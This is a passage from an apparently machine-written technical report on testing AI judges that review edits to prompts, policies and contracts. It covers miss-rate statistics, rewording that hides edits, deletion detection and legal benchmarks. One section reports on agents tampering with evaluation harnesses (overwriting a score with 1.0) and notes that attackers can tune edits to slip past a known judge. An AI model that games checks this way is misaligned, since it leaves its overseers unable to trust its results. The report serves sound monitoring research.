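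Suppose a judge approves 4 of 50 planted harmful edits, which is a miss rate of 8 percent. The usual formula for a 95 percent interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the observed rate and n is the number of edits. Here it gives 0.5 to 15.5 percent. The formula breaks down completely when the judge misses nothing, because the interval shrinks to exactly zero, as though 50 successes had proved the judge perfect. In simulations by Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, such intervals contained the true rate only 92.5 percent of the time even with 100 items. One alternative they recommend is the Wilson interval, with z = 1.96 for 95 percent:

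centre = (p + z²/2n) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

margin = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 4 misses in 50:

centre = (0.080 + 0.038) ÷ 1.077 = 0.110

margin = 1.96 × √(0.00147 + 0.00038) ÷ 1.077 = 0.078

The interval runs from 3.2 to 18.8 percent, so the judge might miss anywhere from about one in 30 harmful edits to nearly one in five. With no misses in 50, the interval runs from 0 to 7.1 percent. The judge would have to catch about 380 harmful edits without a miss to bring the upper end down to 1 percent. Arawjo's software gives no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

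These formulas assume that the cases are independent, but five edits planted in the same long change are not, since a judge that loses track of that change may miss all five. If this dependence halves the effective sample size to 25, the interval for an 8 percent miss rate widens to 2 to 25 percent. The simplest precaution is to use one pair per document, as Mahmud did with his designs. Repeated runs on the same edit also don't count as extra edits.

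### How the models did on harness tampering

Wang and colleagues gave the judge two tasks. In classification (1,765 cases), they pointed to particular lines in a change and asked whether those lines were tampering. In localisation (1,801 cases), the judge had to find the tampering without being pointed to any lines. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Judge | Accuracy when shown the edit | Recall when searching | False alarm rate when searching |
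|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4 | 84.2 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.6 | 74.9 | 6.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 89.1 | 79.0 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.6 | 86.7 | 9.3 |
| Grok 4.6 | 83.6 | 59.8 | 3.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 80.0 | 58.7 | 7.4 |
| fastText, trained | 56.2 | 31.3 | 9.5 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 56.0 | 24.8 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 53.7 | 48.2 | 35.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, fine-tuned | 53.5 | 83.4 | 81.2 |

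Gemini 3.7 Flash and the fine-tuned Qwen, a small model with extra training on this task, had nearly the same accuracy but failed in opposite ways. When searching, Gemini almost never raised a false alarm but missed three-quarters of the tampering. Qwen's recall was close to that of Claude Opus 5, but only because it flagged nearly everything, including 81.2 percent of the benign twins. In classification, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 69.6 percent, compared with Gemini's 30.1. But because 53.5 percent of the edits in the set were tampering, a judge that flagged every edit would have the same accuracy as Qwen and an F1 of 69.7.

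Wang and colleagues conclude that finding an edit is harder than classifying one. This is true for most models, but the table exaggerates the difference because it compares accuracy on benign and harmful edits with recall on harmful edits alone. On balanced accuracy, which is a fairer comparison, Opus 5 scores about 87 percent when it has to find the edit, 3 points below its accuracy when shown the edit. GPT-5.6 Luna drops by about 5 points, and GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't drop.

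Small differences in the table mean little. With 1,765 cases, the margin of error on an accuracy near 90 percent is about 1.4 points, and it is larger if edits within a change succeed or fail together. Opus 5 leads Luna by only 0.8 points.

The false alarm rate counts only flags on the benign twins, not flags on the agent's original edits, because nobody has established whether those edits are harmless. A judge can therefore raise its recall by flagging many suspicious lines, with little penalty to its score. Delcourt and colleagues saw this problem in their own test. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.3-Codex each caught about 87 percent of the planted defects, but when both reviewed unaltered diagrams, human reviewers upheld only 36 percent of the issues GPT-5-mini reported, against 64 percent for GPT-5.3-Codex. A buyer should run the judge on some ordinary changes with no planted defects and have a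 person check what it flags.

A model can also reach the correct verdict for the wrong reason. When shown the edit, Opus 5 correctly named the broken obligation for only half of the tampering edits. Models did better on Mahmud's hardware designs, where they cited the real fault in 94 percent of correct detections.

### From program code to prose

The edits in the harness benchmark are mostly program code, but the same method can be used to build a test for prose, including twin edits that share a location and an apparent purpose. With prose, too, judges that are shown an edit need to be scored separately from judges that have to find it.

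The error rates from the harness don't carry over to prose. Overwriting a score with 1.0 has a definite effect that anyone can confirm by reading or running the program, while the effect of replacing "must" with "should" depends on the executor. The evidence from prose is also less encouraging. Chen and colleagues compared seven judges, mostly small models, at settings where each left its verdict unchanged for at least 90 percent of harmless edits to scientific claims. On average, the judges changed their verdict for only 32 percent of the edits that made a claim broader or stronger. The models and the task differ too much for a direct comparison with the harness results. Still, a company that wants to know how a judge handles changes to its refund policy has to test the judge on policies.

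### How planted edits differ from real ones

Planted faults can be easier to catch than real ones. For 42 of his designs, Mahmud had both a real fault, from a model's failed attempt to write correct code, and an artificial one made by changing a single operation. In 504 judgments of each kind, the 12 judges missed the real fault 28 times and the artificial one 9 times. Mahmud suggests that a swapped operator stands out, while a model's unintended mistake is harder to notice because it is in code written to look right.

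Planted faults can also be harder for models than real ones. In *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (2025), every model repaired a smaller share of the artificial security flaws than of the real ones. In *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), experts could not reliably tell planted bugs from natural ones. This suggests that individual planted faults can be realistic, but a set of them may still be unrepresentative. *DataTrace* (2026) compared planted faults in data-processing systems with ten real incidents. Three models ranked in the same order on both, but the planted faults covered many types, while nearly all the real ones were silent logic errors. Planted edits may therefore be more useful for ranking judges than for estimating how many harmful edits a judge will miss.

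A careless colleague tends to leave a change half finished. In one prompt that Tafreshipour and colleagues found, a developer cut the amount of code to write at a time from 400 lines to 150 but left "the next 400 lines" in a later sentence. Another developer changed "Buy some movies" to "Watch some movies" but kept the label that marked the action as a purchase. A generator told to break a particular rule is unlikely to produce mistakes like these, so the experimenter should add some by hand, such as by raising the refund limit in one paragraph and leaving the old figure in another.

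An adversary's edits are harder to imitate, because someone who knows which model will judge the change can try different wordings on that model until one passes. None of the edits in the harness benchmark were selected this way, so Opus 5's recall may be lower than 84.2 percent against an attacker who has practised on it.

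## Testing whether the judge notices rewording and deletion

The harness benchmark tested judges mostly on program code. For prose, Kaliutau's experiment comes closest to a change reviewer's task. It tests whether a judge that rejects an altered sentence still rejects it after someone has reworded the sentences around it. Such rewording is likely in practice, because a colleague who raises a refund limit may tidy the whole paragraph at the same time, and an author who wants to hide a change could reword the paragraph on purpose.

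### The same edit inside a larger rewrite

Kaliutau took 80 English passages of 47 to 262 words and planted one edit in each. Forty edits changed how possible or certain something was, 29 changed a frequency or quantity ("some streams" became "all streams"), and 11 changed the precision of a figure. Each judge met the edit in three conditions:

- Edit alone: the rest of the passage stayed as it was.
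- Edit inside a rewrite: Gemma 4 31B reworded every other sentence but copied the altered sentence word for word.
- Rewrite with checklist: the judge saw the same rewrite, but its instructions included a short list of things to compare.

Outside the altered sentence, only about 19 percent of the words in a typical rewrite lined up with the source. The altered sentence was identical in all three conditions, and a correct judge would reject it every time. The table shows how often each judge approved it.

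| Judge | Edit alone | Edit inside a rewrite | Rewrite with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 (45%) | 61 of 77 (79%) | 19 of 80 (24%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 (16%) | 60 of 77 (78%) | 1 of 78 (1%) |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 (1%) | 27 of 78 (35%) | 0 of 78 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 (23%) | 0 of 77 |

The totals differ because some calls produced no usable verdict, so Kaliutau compared the two conditions only on passages that had a verdict in both. On those passages, rewriting raised false approvals by 60.0 percentage points for DeepSeek, 35.1 for Gemma, 34.2 for Qwen, and 23.3 for GLM. No judge approved an edit on its own and then rejected it inside the rewrite.

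Chance can't explain such a one-sided pattern. GLM changed its verdict least often, on 17 edits, and each time it approved the edit only after rewriting. If rewriting had no effect, each change of verdict would be equally likely to go either way, and the probability of all 17 going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)^17, or about 1 in 65,000. The missing verdicts can't explain the pattern either, because GLM's approval rate would still have risen by 15 points if all of them had gone against the finding.

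The checklist required the judge to compare factual claims, qualifications, negation, possibility versus necessity, frequency, scope and causal claims, and to reject any version that changed the certainty of a claim, even if "the overall topic and gist match". With these instructions, false approvals of the rewrites fell by 76.0 points for DeepSeek, 54.5 for Gemma, 34.2 for Qwen and 24.0 for GLM. Even so, Gemma approved about a quarter of the rewrites.

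DeepSeek's verdicts on the passage in which "often" became "always" fit this pattern. It rejected the edit when shown it alone, called it minor and approved it when it was part of the rewrite, and rejected it again when given the checklist. In that last verdict, it also cited a second change, in the scope of the passage's final claim.

The rewriting model had introduced that second change by accident, and most of the rewrites Kaliutau reviewed contained a possible side edit like it. Most of these side edits gave the judge another reason to reject, which makes its approvals without the checklist look worse. A few made approval easier to defend. In one rewrite, the sentence after the planted "always" softened the claim by mentioning an exception.

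The side edits also make the checklist's success harder to interpret, because a judge could have rejected a rewrite for a side edit without noticing the planted one. Nobody knows how often the checklist would lead a judge to reject a good paraphrase. The harmless versions in the experiment changed only a heading, so a judge that rejected every reworded passage would have accepted them and still rejected every version with a planted edit. Before adopting a checklist, a company should test it on rewordings that people have confirmed to be harmless.

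All four judges were mid-sized or fast models, so the effect may differ in size for the strongest models. Gemma was also judging its own rewrites, which might have made it lenient, although it had already approved 45 percent of the edits when they were shown on their own.

A checklist for a refund policy would need different entries. Explanatory passages rarely contain obligations, so Kaliutau's list doesn't cover who must approve a refund or which charges are exempt. Weng and colleagues' annotators compared policies on six dimensions, including force, scope and exceptions. Those dimensions would make a reasonable starting list, but nobody has tested them as a checklist.

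### Why similarity scores miss small changes

A cheaper approach is to compute how similar the two texts are and approve the change if the score is high. One common score, the Jaccard index, divides the number of different words that the texts share by the number of different words in either:

word overlap = (words in both texts) ÷ (words in at least one text)

The original refund rule, "Refunds over $200 must be approved by a manager, except for duplicate charges", has 13 different words. If an edit changes $200 to $500, the two versions combined have 14 different words and share 12 of them, for a score of 0.86. The table gives the scores for other edits.

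| Edited rule | Word overlap with the original | Same meaning? |
|---|---|---|
| Charges over $200 must be approved by a manager, except for duplicate refunds. | 1.00 | No |
| Refunds over $200 must not be approved by a manager, except for duplicate charges. | 0.93 | No |
| Refunds over $500 must be approved by a manager, except for duplicate charges. | 0.86 | No |
| A manager has to sign off on any refund above $200 unless it is for a duplicate charge. | 0.20 | Yes |

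The only harmless edit gets by far the lowest score. The problem is worse in a long document. If a 5,000-word prompt uses both "must" and "should" in many places, swapping one for the other in the refund rule leaves the set of words unchanged, so the score is a perfect 1.00.

Researchers have known about this weakness since at least 2019, when Zhang, Baldridge and He published PAWS (Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling), a dataset of sentence pairs that share most of their words but don't always mean the same thing. The first edit in the table scrambles words in the same way, by swapping "refunds" and "charges".

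Embedding similarity is meant to compare meaning instead of wording. A model converts each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with related content get similar lists. A program then measures how close the two lists are. This handles the harmless paraphrase better, because "sign off" and "approve" are related. But a rule and its negation are also closely related, since both concern managers, refunds and duplicate charges. Inserting "not" or changing an amount may move the embedding only slightly, and the score doesn't show which part of the text caused the difference.

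In *ImReq*, Inthongsuk, Balee and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that rewrites software requirements and reports both kinds of score next to each rewrite. They warn that high similarity doesn't rule out an inserted negation or a changed number, and they leave the decision to the user. This is sensible, because a low score can help a reviewer spot heavy rewriting, but a high score is no reason to approve a change.

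### Finding deleted lines

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave models a document and a copy with about a tenth of the lines removed, and asked them to list the missing lines. The documents were poems, number sequences and GitHub pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code). The 4,302 cases averaged about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), which is no longer than many system prompts.

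The researchers scored the answers by F1, so models lost points for listing extra lines. A model that copied out the whole original would find every missing line, but nine-tenths of its list would be wrong, and its F1 would be about 18 percent. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best of the 14 models, averaging 71.2 percent with extended reasoning. GPT-4.1 averaged 49.3 percent. No model scored above 40 percent on pull requests.

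To compare deletion with insertion, Fu and colleagues added lines about Harry Potter to the copies, roughly as many as they had removed in the main test, and asked three models to find the added lines. The table gives F1 scores in percent.

| Lines to find | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4.1-mini | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed from poems | 73.5 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| Added to poems | 99.5 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
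| Removed from pull requests | 35.7 | 31.3 | 29.0 |
| Added to pull requests | 97.1 | 92.1 | 86.2 |

On average, the models scored 56.9 points lower on removed lines than on inserted ones. But the comparison exaggerates the difference, because a line about Harry Potter stands out in a poem or in code even to a reader who hasn't seen the original. An extra exception added to a refund policy, in the same style as the rest, would be harder to spot.

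Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing. Fu and colleagues suggest that deleting many lines leaves long gaps, which a model can fill by reciting the original until the next surviving line, while scattered single deletions keep interrupting the recitation. The scoring may also explain part of the effect, since one wrongly listed line lowers F1 more when only a few lines are missing. Either way, this is a problem for a reviewer, because a harmful edit to a policy may remove just one sentence.

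All three models that the researchers tested also did worse on poems when the instructions came after the two documents instead of before them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 78.8 to 66.1 percent. The order made little difference on pull requests. Telling a judge what to look for before showing it the texts is an easy precaution.

### Why a gap is hard to see

Fu and colleagues propose that models miss deletions because of attention, a mechanism current language models use. As a model processes each token, it computes how relevant the other available tokens are and draws information from the most relevant ones. A deleted line leaves no token in the copy, so the model has nothing to attend to at the gap.

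To test this, they put the marker "missing line" wherever they had removed something. Average scores rose from 66.9 to 83.3 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 35.5 to 52.1 percent for GPT-4.1-mini, and from 40.2 to 62.1 percent for Llama 4 Maverick.

This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. The markers also show how many lines are missing and where, which would help any reader. The deleted line is still in the original, so a model could in principle find it by looking for each original line in the copy. Even with the markers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 64.9 percent on pull requests, so it must have had some other difficulty with them.

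Inserting markers requires knowing where the gaps are. A company that has kept the approved version can easily find the gaps with a diff, which lists every deleted line.

### Newer models and reordered documents

These scores date from 2025, and later models have improved on the simpler texts. In *Croissant Tasks* (Benjelloun, Martins Bianco and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent rebuilt the AbsenceBench test from a written description and reran it. A model labelled Claude 4 Sonnet scored 98.6 percent on poems and 100 percent on number sequences. On pull requests, the two reported scores were 23.4 and 44.7 percent. The AbsenceBench website, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, still ranks Gemini 2.5 Flash first and covers only the original 14 models, so it has no score for a 2026 frontier model.

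Reordering makes deletions harder to find. If two versions of a policy each have 100 paragraphs in the same order, a reader can compare them in about 100 steps. If the author has also shuffled the paragraphs, the reader may have to compare every old paragraph with every new one, which takes 10,000 comparisons. *No More Free Lunch* (Singhal, Bertsch and colleagues, 2026) groups 22 tasks by how fast the work they require grows with the length of the text. It puts finding deletions from an aligned copy in the easier group and from a shuffled copy in the harder one.

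They then trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on each task. As the texts grew from 2,000 to 32,000 tokens, its average score fell from 91.0 to 78.8 percent on the easier group and from 85.1 to 51.1 percent on the harder one. These averages combine very different tasks and come from one small model, so they are only a rough guide to policy review. A company can still avoid the problem by asking authors to submit reordering and wording changes separately.

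Deletion may also be a smaller share of the damage when a strong model writes the edit. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026), deletion accounted for 70 to 73 percent of the damage GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano did to documents they edited, but 22 to 27 percent of the damage Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did. Most of the stronger models' damage was altered or invented content.

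### When the new text is much shorter

Suppose a company condenses a ten-page refund policy into a one-page system prompt. Most of the policy's sentences will be missing from the prompt, usually for good reason, and a program that compares the texts will mark nearly everything as changed. The judge has to decide which omissions matter.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied a similar task in medicine, where AI tools turn a consultation into a short clinical note. They checked notes against the transcript, then made copies with one error each. In 293 copies they removed a fact, such as an allergy, and in 202 they added or altered something. A judge then read one note at a time, along with the transcript.

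They measured how often the judge gave a flawed note a lower score than its correct version, counting a tie as half. A judge that guesses would score 0.50. Across eight designs for the judge, the result was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts but 0.50 to 0.63 for missing ones. In real use, a judge has no correct version to compare against, and the results were worse under that condition. The design that scored highest on missing facts flagged 8.3 percent of the notes with a missing fact and 6.5 percent of the complete notes.

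The obvious remedies did little. One judge already in commercial use was instructed that omissions are not errors, and removing that instruction didn't help. Telling the judge to report omissions raised its detection rate to 25.6 percent, but it also flagged 12.1 percent of complete notes. Asking eight times instead of once helped only slightly, and prompts rewritten by an automatic optimiser did no better on cases the optimiser hadn't seen.

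Changing the task worked better. In one method, a model lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note and grades how important each one is. It then checks the note for each fact separately, and the system flags the note if any critical fact is missing. In the other method, the judge gets a single call with instructions to list the facts and check them one by one, and it can reason at length before answering. For both methods, the table counts flags using a rule that the researchers chose after seeing some of the results.

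| Method | Notes with a missing fact flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score, averaged over eight calls | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Yes or no verdict on accuracy and completeness, eight calls | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Separate check of each fact | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| List and check in one call, majority of three runs | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The yes-or-no judge has the highest detection rate only because it flags so much, including about a third of the complete notes. Of the two methods with few false alarms, the single call finds more omissions and costs less, but it returns only a score. The separate check identifies the missing fact, so the human reviewer doesn't have to reread the whole transcript.

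Both methods still miss most omissions. They do better on omissions graded critical, of which the single call caught 59 percent and the separate check caught 40 percent.

The separate check may succeed because Fox and colleagues built their test in much the same way, by listing facts and removing one. They counter that another fact-checking method, with its own prompts and list of facts, ranked the notes just as well. A physician who didn't know which method had given which verdict also agreed with the separate check on all ten of the disputed notes the researchers selected. However, the physician was one of the authors, and ten notes is a small sample.

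The method suits a refund policy well because someone can list its obligations, limits and exceptions once, when the company approves it, and reuse the list for every later change. Each rule on the list should get its own verdict rather than being averaged with the others. A typical clinical note had about 38 facts to check, so omitting one barely changed the average. At the same false alarm rate of 2.1 percent, flagging any missing critical fact caught 20.6 percent of omissions, while a threshold on the average caught 7.6 percent.

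Both methods usually missed a deletion when the note mentioned the same fact elsewhere. The single call caught only 4 of 57 such deletions, and the separate check caught none. Policies also contain repetition. An edit could delete the rule that a manager must approve refunds over $200 but leave an example in which a manager approves a $300 refund. A judge that looks for any mention of manager approval will find one, even though the requirement is gone. The list should therefore record that the approval is compulsory, and the judge should have to quote the sentence that requires it.

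These results come mostly from one GPT-family model that had to answer without extended reasoning. A Gemini model, tested with two of the eight designs, was also much better at spotting added and altered facts than missing ones. But with one of those designs it flagged 19 to 21 percent of notes with omissions at a false alarm rate below 4 percent, so the choice of model matters.

People may not do much better. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted omissions. They caught objective errors at a similar rate.

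### When the judge never sees the original

Some judges have only the new version and a general idea of what it should contain. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this situation with answer keys, each a list of synonyms from the dictionary database WordNet. The researchers either added two wrong words or removed two right ones, then asked a model to correct the key.

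| Reviewer | Wrong words caught | Missing words restored | Words added per complete key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71% | 10% | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 86% | 15% | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 86% | 38% | 5.5 |

The 72B model restored more of the missing words, but it also added between five and six words to keys that were already complete. WordNet doesn't list every synonym, so some of those additions may have been correct. Still, a policy reviewer that behaved like this would make so many suggestions that one real omission would be hard to find among them.

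The researchers also gave GPT-5.1 a task with no such ambiguity. It saw a list of 15 words, a rule such as "contains a double letter", and a key that was supposed to name every word that fits. It restored 64 percent of the missing words, but it also added words to 54 percent of the complete keys. Chen and colleagues subtract the second figure from the first and conclude that they can't distinguish its success from its habit of adding words. That is somewhat harsh, since restoring a particular missing word is harder than adding any word, but a reviewer that adds words to more than half of the complete keys is still not usable.

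Extended reasoning may help where the model can check items one at a time. In a related task, where GPT-5.1 had to write the complete list of matching words itself, turning on reasoning raised its F1 from 67 to 98 percent. Fox and colleagues found a smaller benefit for one judge, whose score on missing facts rose from 0.57 to 0.67 with reasoning. Checking each fact separately reached 0.79 without reasoning.

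A company reviewing a change to its refund policy should give the judge the approved text, so that the judge doesn't have to guess what ought to be there. This doesn't help when a clause is missing from both versions, such as a limit on liability that a contract never had.

### Failing to notice an edit and misjudging it

AbsenceBench tests whether a model notices a deletion, but not whether it can tell if the deletion matters. In Kaliutau's experiment, the judge gives a verdict on the whole passage, so a wrong approval can mean that it missed the edit or that it noticed the edit and judged it unimportant.

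The judges' explanations give some evidence of whether they missed an edit or noticed it and misjudged it. Kaliutau searched the explanations for the 166 wrongly approved rewrites for both the original word and its replacement. Both appeared in 13 of Qwen's 27 explanations, 5 of GLM's 18, 8 of DeepSeek's 60 and none of Gemma's 61. At least some of Qwen's errors therefore look like misjudgments. Explanations that lack one or both words are weaker evidence that the judge missed the edit, because each had to be under 35 words and the judge may have noticed the edit without mentioning it.

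The checklist doesn't settle the question, because it gave judges both a list of places to look and a rule that a change in certainty is enough to reject a passage. Giving some judges only the list and others only the rule would show which part helped. In an earlier study of 40 topics, Kaliutau also showed judges a word-by-word comparison, and the checklist reduced false approvals more. That is weak evidence of misjudgment, because a word-by-word comparison is hard to use when almost every sentence has changed.

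To tell whether a judge missed an edit or misjudged it, a tester can run the judge twice on each planted edit. In one run, the judge lists every difference between the texts without giving a verdict. In the other, the tester points to the edit and asks whether it is benign.

| Does the judge list the harmful edit? | Does it reject the edit when shown it? | Likely problem | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|
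| Yes | Yes | None on this edit | Check that it also rejects the edit in a normal review |
| Yes | No | It misjudges the edit | State in the instructions which changes are never minor |
| No | Yes | It overlooks the edit | Have a program or a list of rules point out what changed |
| No | No | It overlooks and misjudges the edit | Do both, or use another model |

The check in the first row is necessary because DeepSeek rejected the shift from "often" to "always" in isolation but approved the full rewrite, even though it could identify the shift. Its standard had changed with the surrounding text. That shift may well be minor in a magazine article, and a general-purpose judge has no information about how much a word matters to a particular company. The finance director can supply this by stating in the judge's instructions that any change, however small, to an amount, an exception or the word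 "must" in the refund policy counts as a change of meaning.

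## Reviewing contracts and published policies

A judge can find every edited word in a contract and still miss the damage, because an edit may affect a clause many pages away. *Better Call CLAUSE* (Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli et al., 2025) gives the example of a contract that grants rights to each side's "Affiliates", defined by majority ownership. An edit extends the definition to any firm with a "strategic partnership". Every clause that mentions affiliates now covers more companies, but a diff shows only the change to the definition.

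Cross-references break in a similar way. If someone inserts a new section 5, the old section 9 becomes section 10, and a reference to "the liability cap in section 9" now points to the wrong clause.

A waiver of consequential damages stops one side from claiming for knock-on losses such as lost profits. In *Perini Corp. v. Greate Bay Hotel & Casino*, which Roy Choudhury and colleagues cite, the lack of such a waiver led to a liability of $14.5 million, over twenty times the fee for the work.

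An edit can also conflict with a law that the contract never mentions. Many American states require landlords to return a deposit within 14 to 30 days, so changing a lease's deadline from 21 days to 60 may break the law. A language model judging the edit can't discover this from the two versions of the lease.

A program can list every use of a defined term and every section number. For less obvious links between passages, *ContraVis* (2026) describes a tool that gives a model each paragraph together with the paragraphs it refers to or resembles. The model must quote the conflicting passages word for word, which lets a lawyer check them quickly.

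### Ten kinds of planted flaw

CLAUSE is the largest of these tests. Roy Choudhury and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash to plant flaws in contracts from two public collections, CUAD (about 510 commercial contracts) and ContractNLI (about 607 contracts, mostly non-disclosure agreements). This produced 7,514 altered contracts with 23,955 edits in total. Many of the altered contracts are versions of the same original, so the test has far fewer than 7,514 independent cases.

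There are five kinds of flaw. Each can conflict with another part of the contract or with the law, which makes ten categories.

| Flaw | Conflict within the contract | Conflict with the law |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | "Shall deliver" becomes "shall make every effort to deliver", but another clause requires strict delivery | Disabled employees get accommodations only "as deemed appropriate" |
| Omission | A definition loses an item that a later clause requires | The contract drops a compulsory consumer protection |
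| Misaligned terminology | The contract switches between terms without defining them | A term departs from its meaning in a statute |
| Structural flaw | A clause appears in two places with conflicting effects | A compulsory disclosure sits in an unrelated section |
| Inconsistency | Invoices are due in 45 days, but late fees start after 30 | A landlord gets 60 days to return a deposit |

Gemini 2.5 Flash then checked every edit. For conflicts with the law, it also received text from the legal websites that the generating model had cited, if the links worked. It was instructed to reject an edit if the contradiction was subtle or took legal expertise to spot, or if it was in doubt. This makes the labels more trustworthy, but it also removes the subtle edits that a company most needs help with.

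One legal expert also confirmed that the ten categories were realistic. Three specialists in language processing, who were not lawyers, reviewed 13,275 of the 23,955 edits and upheld 98.58 percent of those. (The paper calls this sample a quarter of the dataset, but it is more than half.) The three agreed with each other almost perfectly, as expected after a filter had removed the doubtful cases.

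### Which tasks include the original contract

In the detection task, a model answers yes or no when asked whether a contract contains any discrepancy. Roy Choudhury and colleagues write that the models received both the original and the altered contract, but their published prompt has room for only one document and refers to "this document". The models may have seen each version separately, which is a different task from comparing the two.

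The other two tasks supply only the altered text. In one, the model decides whether the text contradicts itself or the law. Most scores on CUAD contracts were between 50 and 55 percent, about what guessing would achieve, since the published prompt offers two answers. In the other, the model finds the flaw, explains it and cites the law it breaks. Every model averaged below 14 percent at naming the right law.

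### Reading one row of the results

On the detection task, Gemini 2.5 Flash's figures for legal inconsistencies in CUAD contracts were 48.1 percent accuracy, 48.7 percent precision and 92.4 percent recall. The recall looks excellent until one works out how many unaltered contracts the model also flagged. The three figures together determine this. For every 1,000 contracts, they imply:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
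|---|---|---|---|
| Altered | 457 | 38 | 495 |
| Unaltered | 481 | 24 | 505 |

The model flagged 481 of 505 unaltered contracts, a false alarm rate of 95 percent. It flagged unaltered contracts slightly more often than altered ones, so a judge that flagged every contract would have had better accuracy, precision and recall.

The same calculation for the other three models gives these results:

| Judge | Altered contracts flagged | Unaltered contracts flagged |
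|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 77% | 73% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70% | 88% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51% | 83% |

A model that couldn't detect the flaws should flag both groups equally often. GPT-4o-mini and Llama did much worse than that, which suggests a fault in the test, such as a scoring error or some other difference between the two groups of files. Some of the flags counted as false alarms may also be correct, because real contracts often contain small inconsistencies and the prompt covered *any* discrepancy.

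All four models are small and dated, so CLAUSE is weak evidence about how a current model would perform. It is still useful as a catalogue of dangerous edits.

### Current models on errors and redlines

*ContractScrub*, a benchmark from 2026, tests models on the last check lawyers make before a contract is signed. Experienced lawyers prepared contracts with errors such as misused defined terms, wrong references and inconsistent language. Only one frontier model found more than 60 percent of the errors, averaged across categories. A reviewer who has the previous version can see where the edits are, but still has to find the references and definitions those edits broke.

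A redline is a draft with one side's proposed changes marked. RedlineBench, a benchmark from the companies micro1 and Crosby, simulates negotiations over software contracts. After the opening round, a model receives the other side's redline and its own client's instructions and returns a new redline. Attorneys wrote the scoring criteria, and three language models applied them by majority vote. GPT-5.5 scored highest overall with 50.5 percent, followed by Claude Fable 5 with 47.3, Gemini 3.5 Flash with 45.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 with 44.4.

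The models were far better at accepting changes than at resisting them. They met 80 to 99 percent of the criteria where the attorneys would keep the other side's edit, but only 6 to 50 percent where the attorneys would push back. The gap was widest in a scenario that described the deal as a must-win, but it was also large in the two scenarios without that instruction.

micro1 attributes this to a habit of agreeing. Inactivity may be part of the explanation, because a model that overlooks an edit leaves it in place, exactly as if it had decided to accept it. Claude Opus 4.8, which had the largest gap, made an average of 10.8 changes per task. GPT-5.5, which had the smallest, made 27.0, close to the attorneys' 29.5. A company can reduce this risk by requiring a separate verdict on every marked change, so that silence never counts as approval.

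Models also make bigger edits than attorneys. The attorneys' changes averaged 101 characters, while the models' averages ranged from 318 to 518. Bigger edits make the next review harder, since Kaliutau's judges approved more harmful edits when the surrounding text had also changed.

### Knowing what an edit means for the client

A model may examine every edit and still fail to identify why one matters. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026) includes a test of Japanese contract review in which a model is given a scenario and one clause from the other party, then lists the risks, the points to negotiate and a better wording. Claude Opus 5.5 covered 47.8 percent of the points on checklists drawn from official commentary, though Opus also graded the answers, so its score may be inflated. The checklists emphasise consequences for start-ups, such as problems in a later sale or stock market listing, which a careful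 reader unfamiliar with start-ups could easily miss.

Whether a revision is acceptable also depends on the company. *Streamlining Industrial Contract Management with Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (Topollai, Dimlioglu and colleagues, 2025) used 430 real revisions from a utility company's contracts. The researchers labelled a revision unacceptable if the negotiators had edited the revised clause again, and acceptable otherwise. A Llama model without special training classified 65.7 percent of the revisions correctly, slightly below the 66.7 percent it would have scored by always answering "acceptable".

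A much simpler classifier, trained on about 27,000 artificial revisions, reached 84.7 percent. That figure is probably too high, because the researchers filtered the training examples using the same real revisions and labels they later tested on. Still, the comparison suggests a judge needs the company's past decisions or a written list of its positions.

Many companies record their positions in a template. Topollai and colleagues mention a 2024 system that finds departures from a template by testing entailment, or whether one text follows from another. As with the refund rules, the comparison should run in both directions. If a supplier's template requires delivery within 10 days and the draft requires it within 5, the template's term follows from the draft's. The stricter duty is revealed only by testing whether the draft's term also follows from the template's.

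### Changes to published policies

Companies often publish accounts of how a policy has changed. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared such accounts with the texts of AI companies' safety frameworks, which state how a company will test its models for dangerous abilities and respond to the results. It traced 710 commitments across twelve revisions by seven companies.

Zhu counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, trigger, responsible party, strength, disclosure or consequence. Under the codebook, removing an item from a list that begins with "including" is material, because the list defines what the rule covers, but removing one from a list that begins with "for example" is not.

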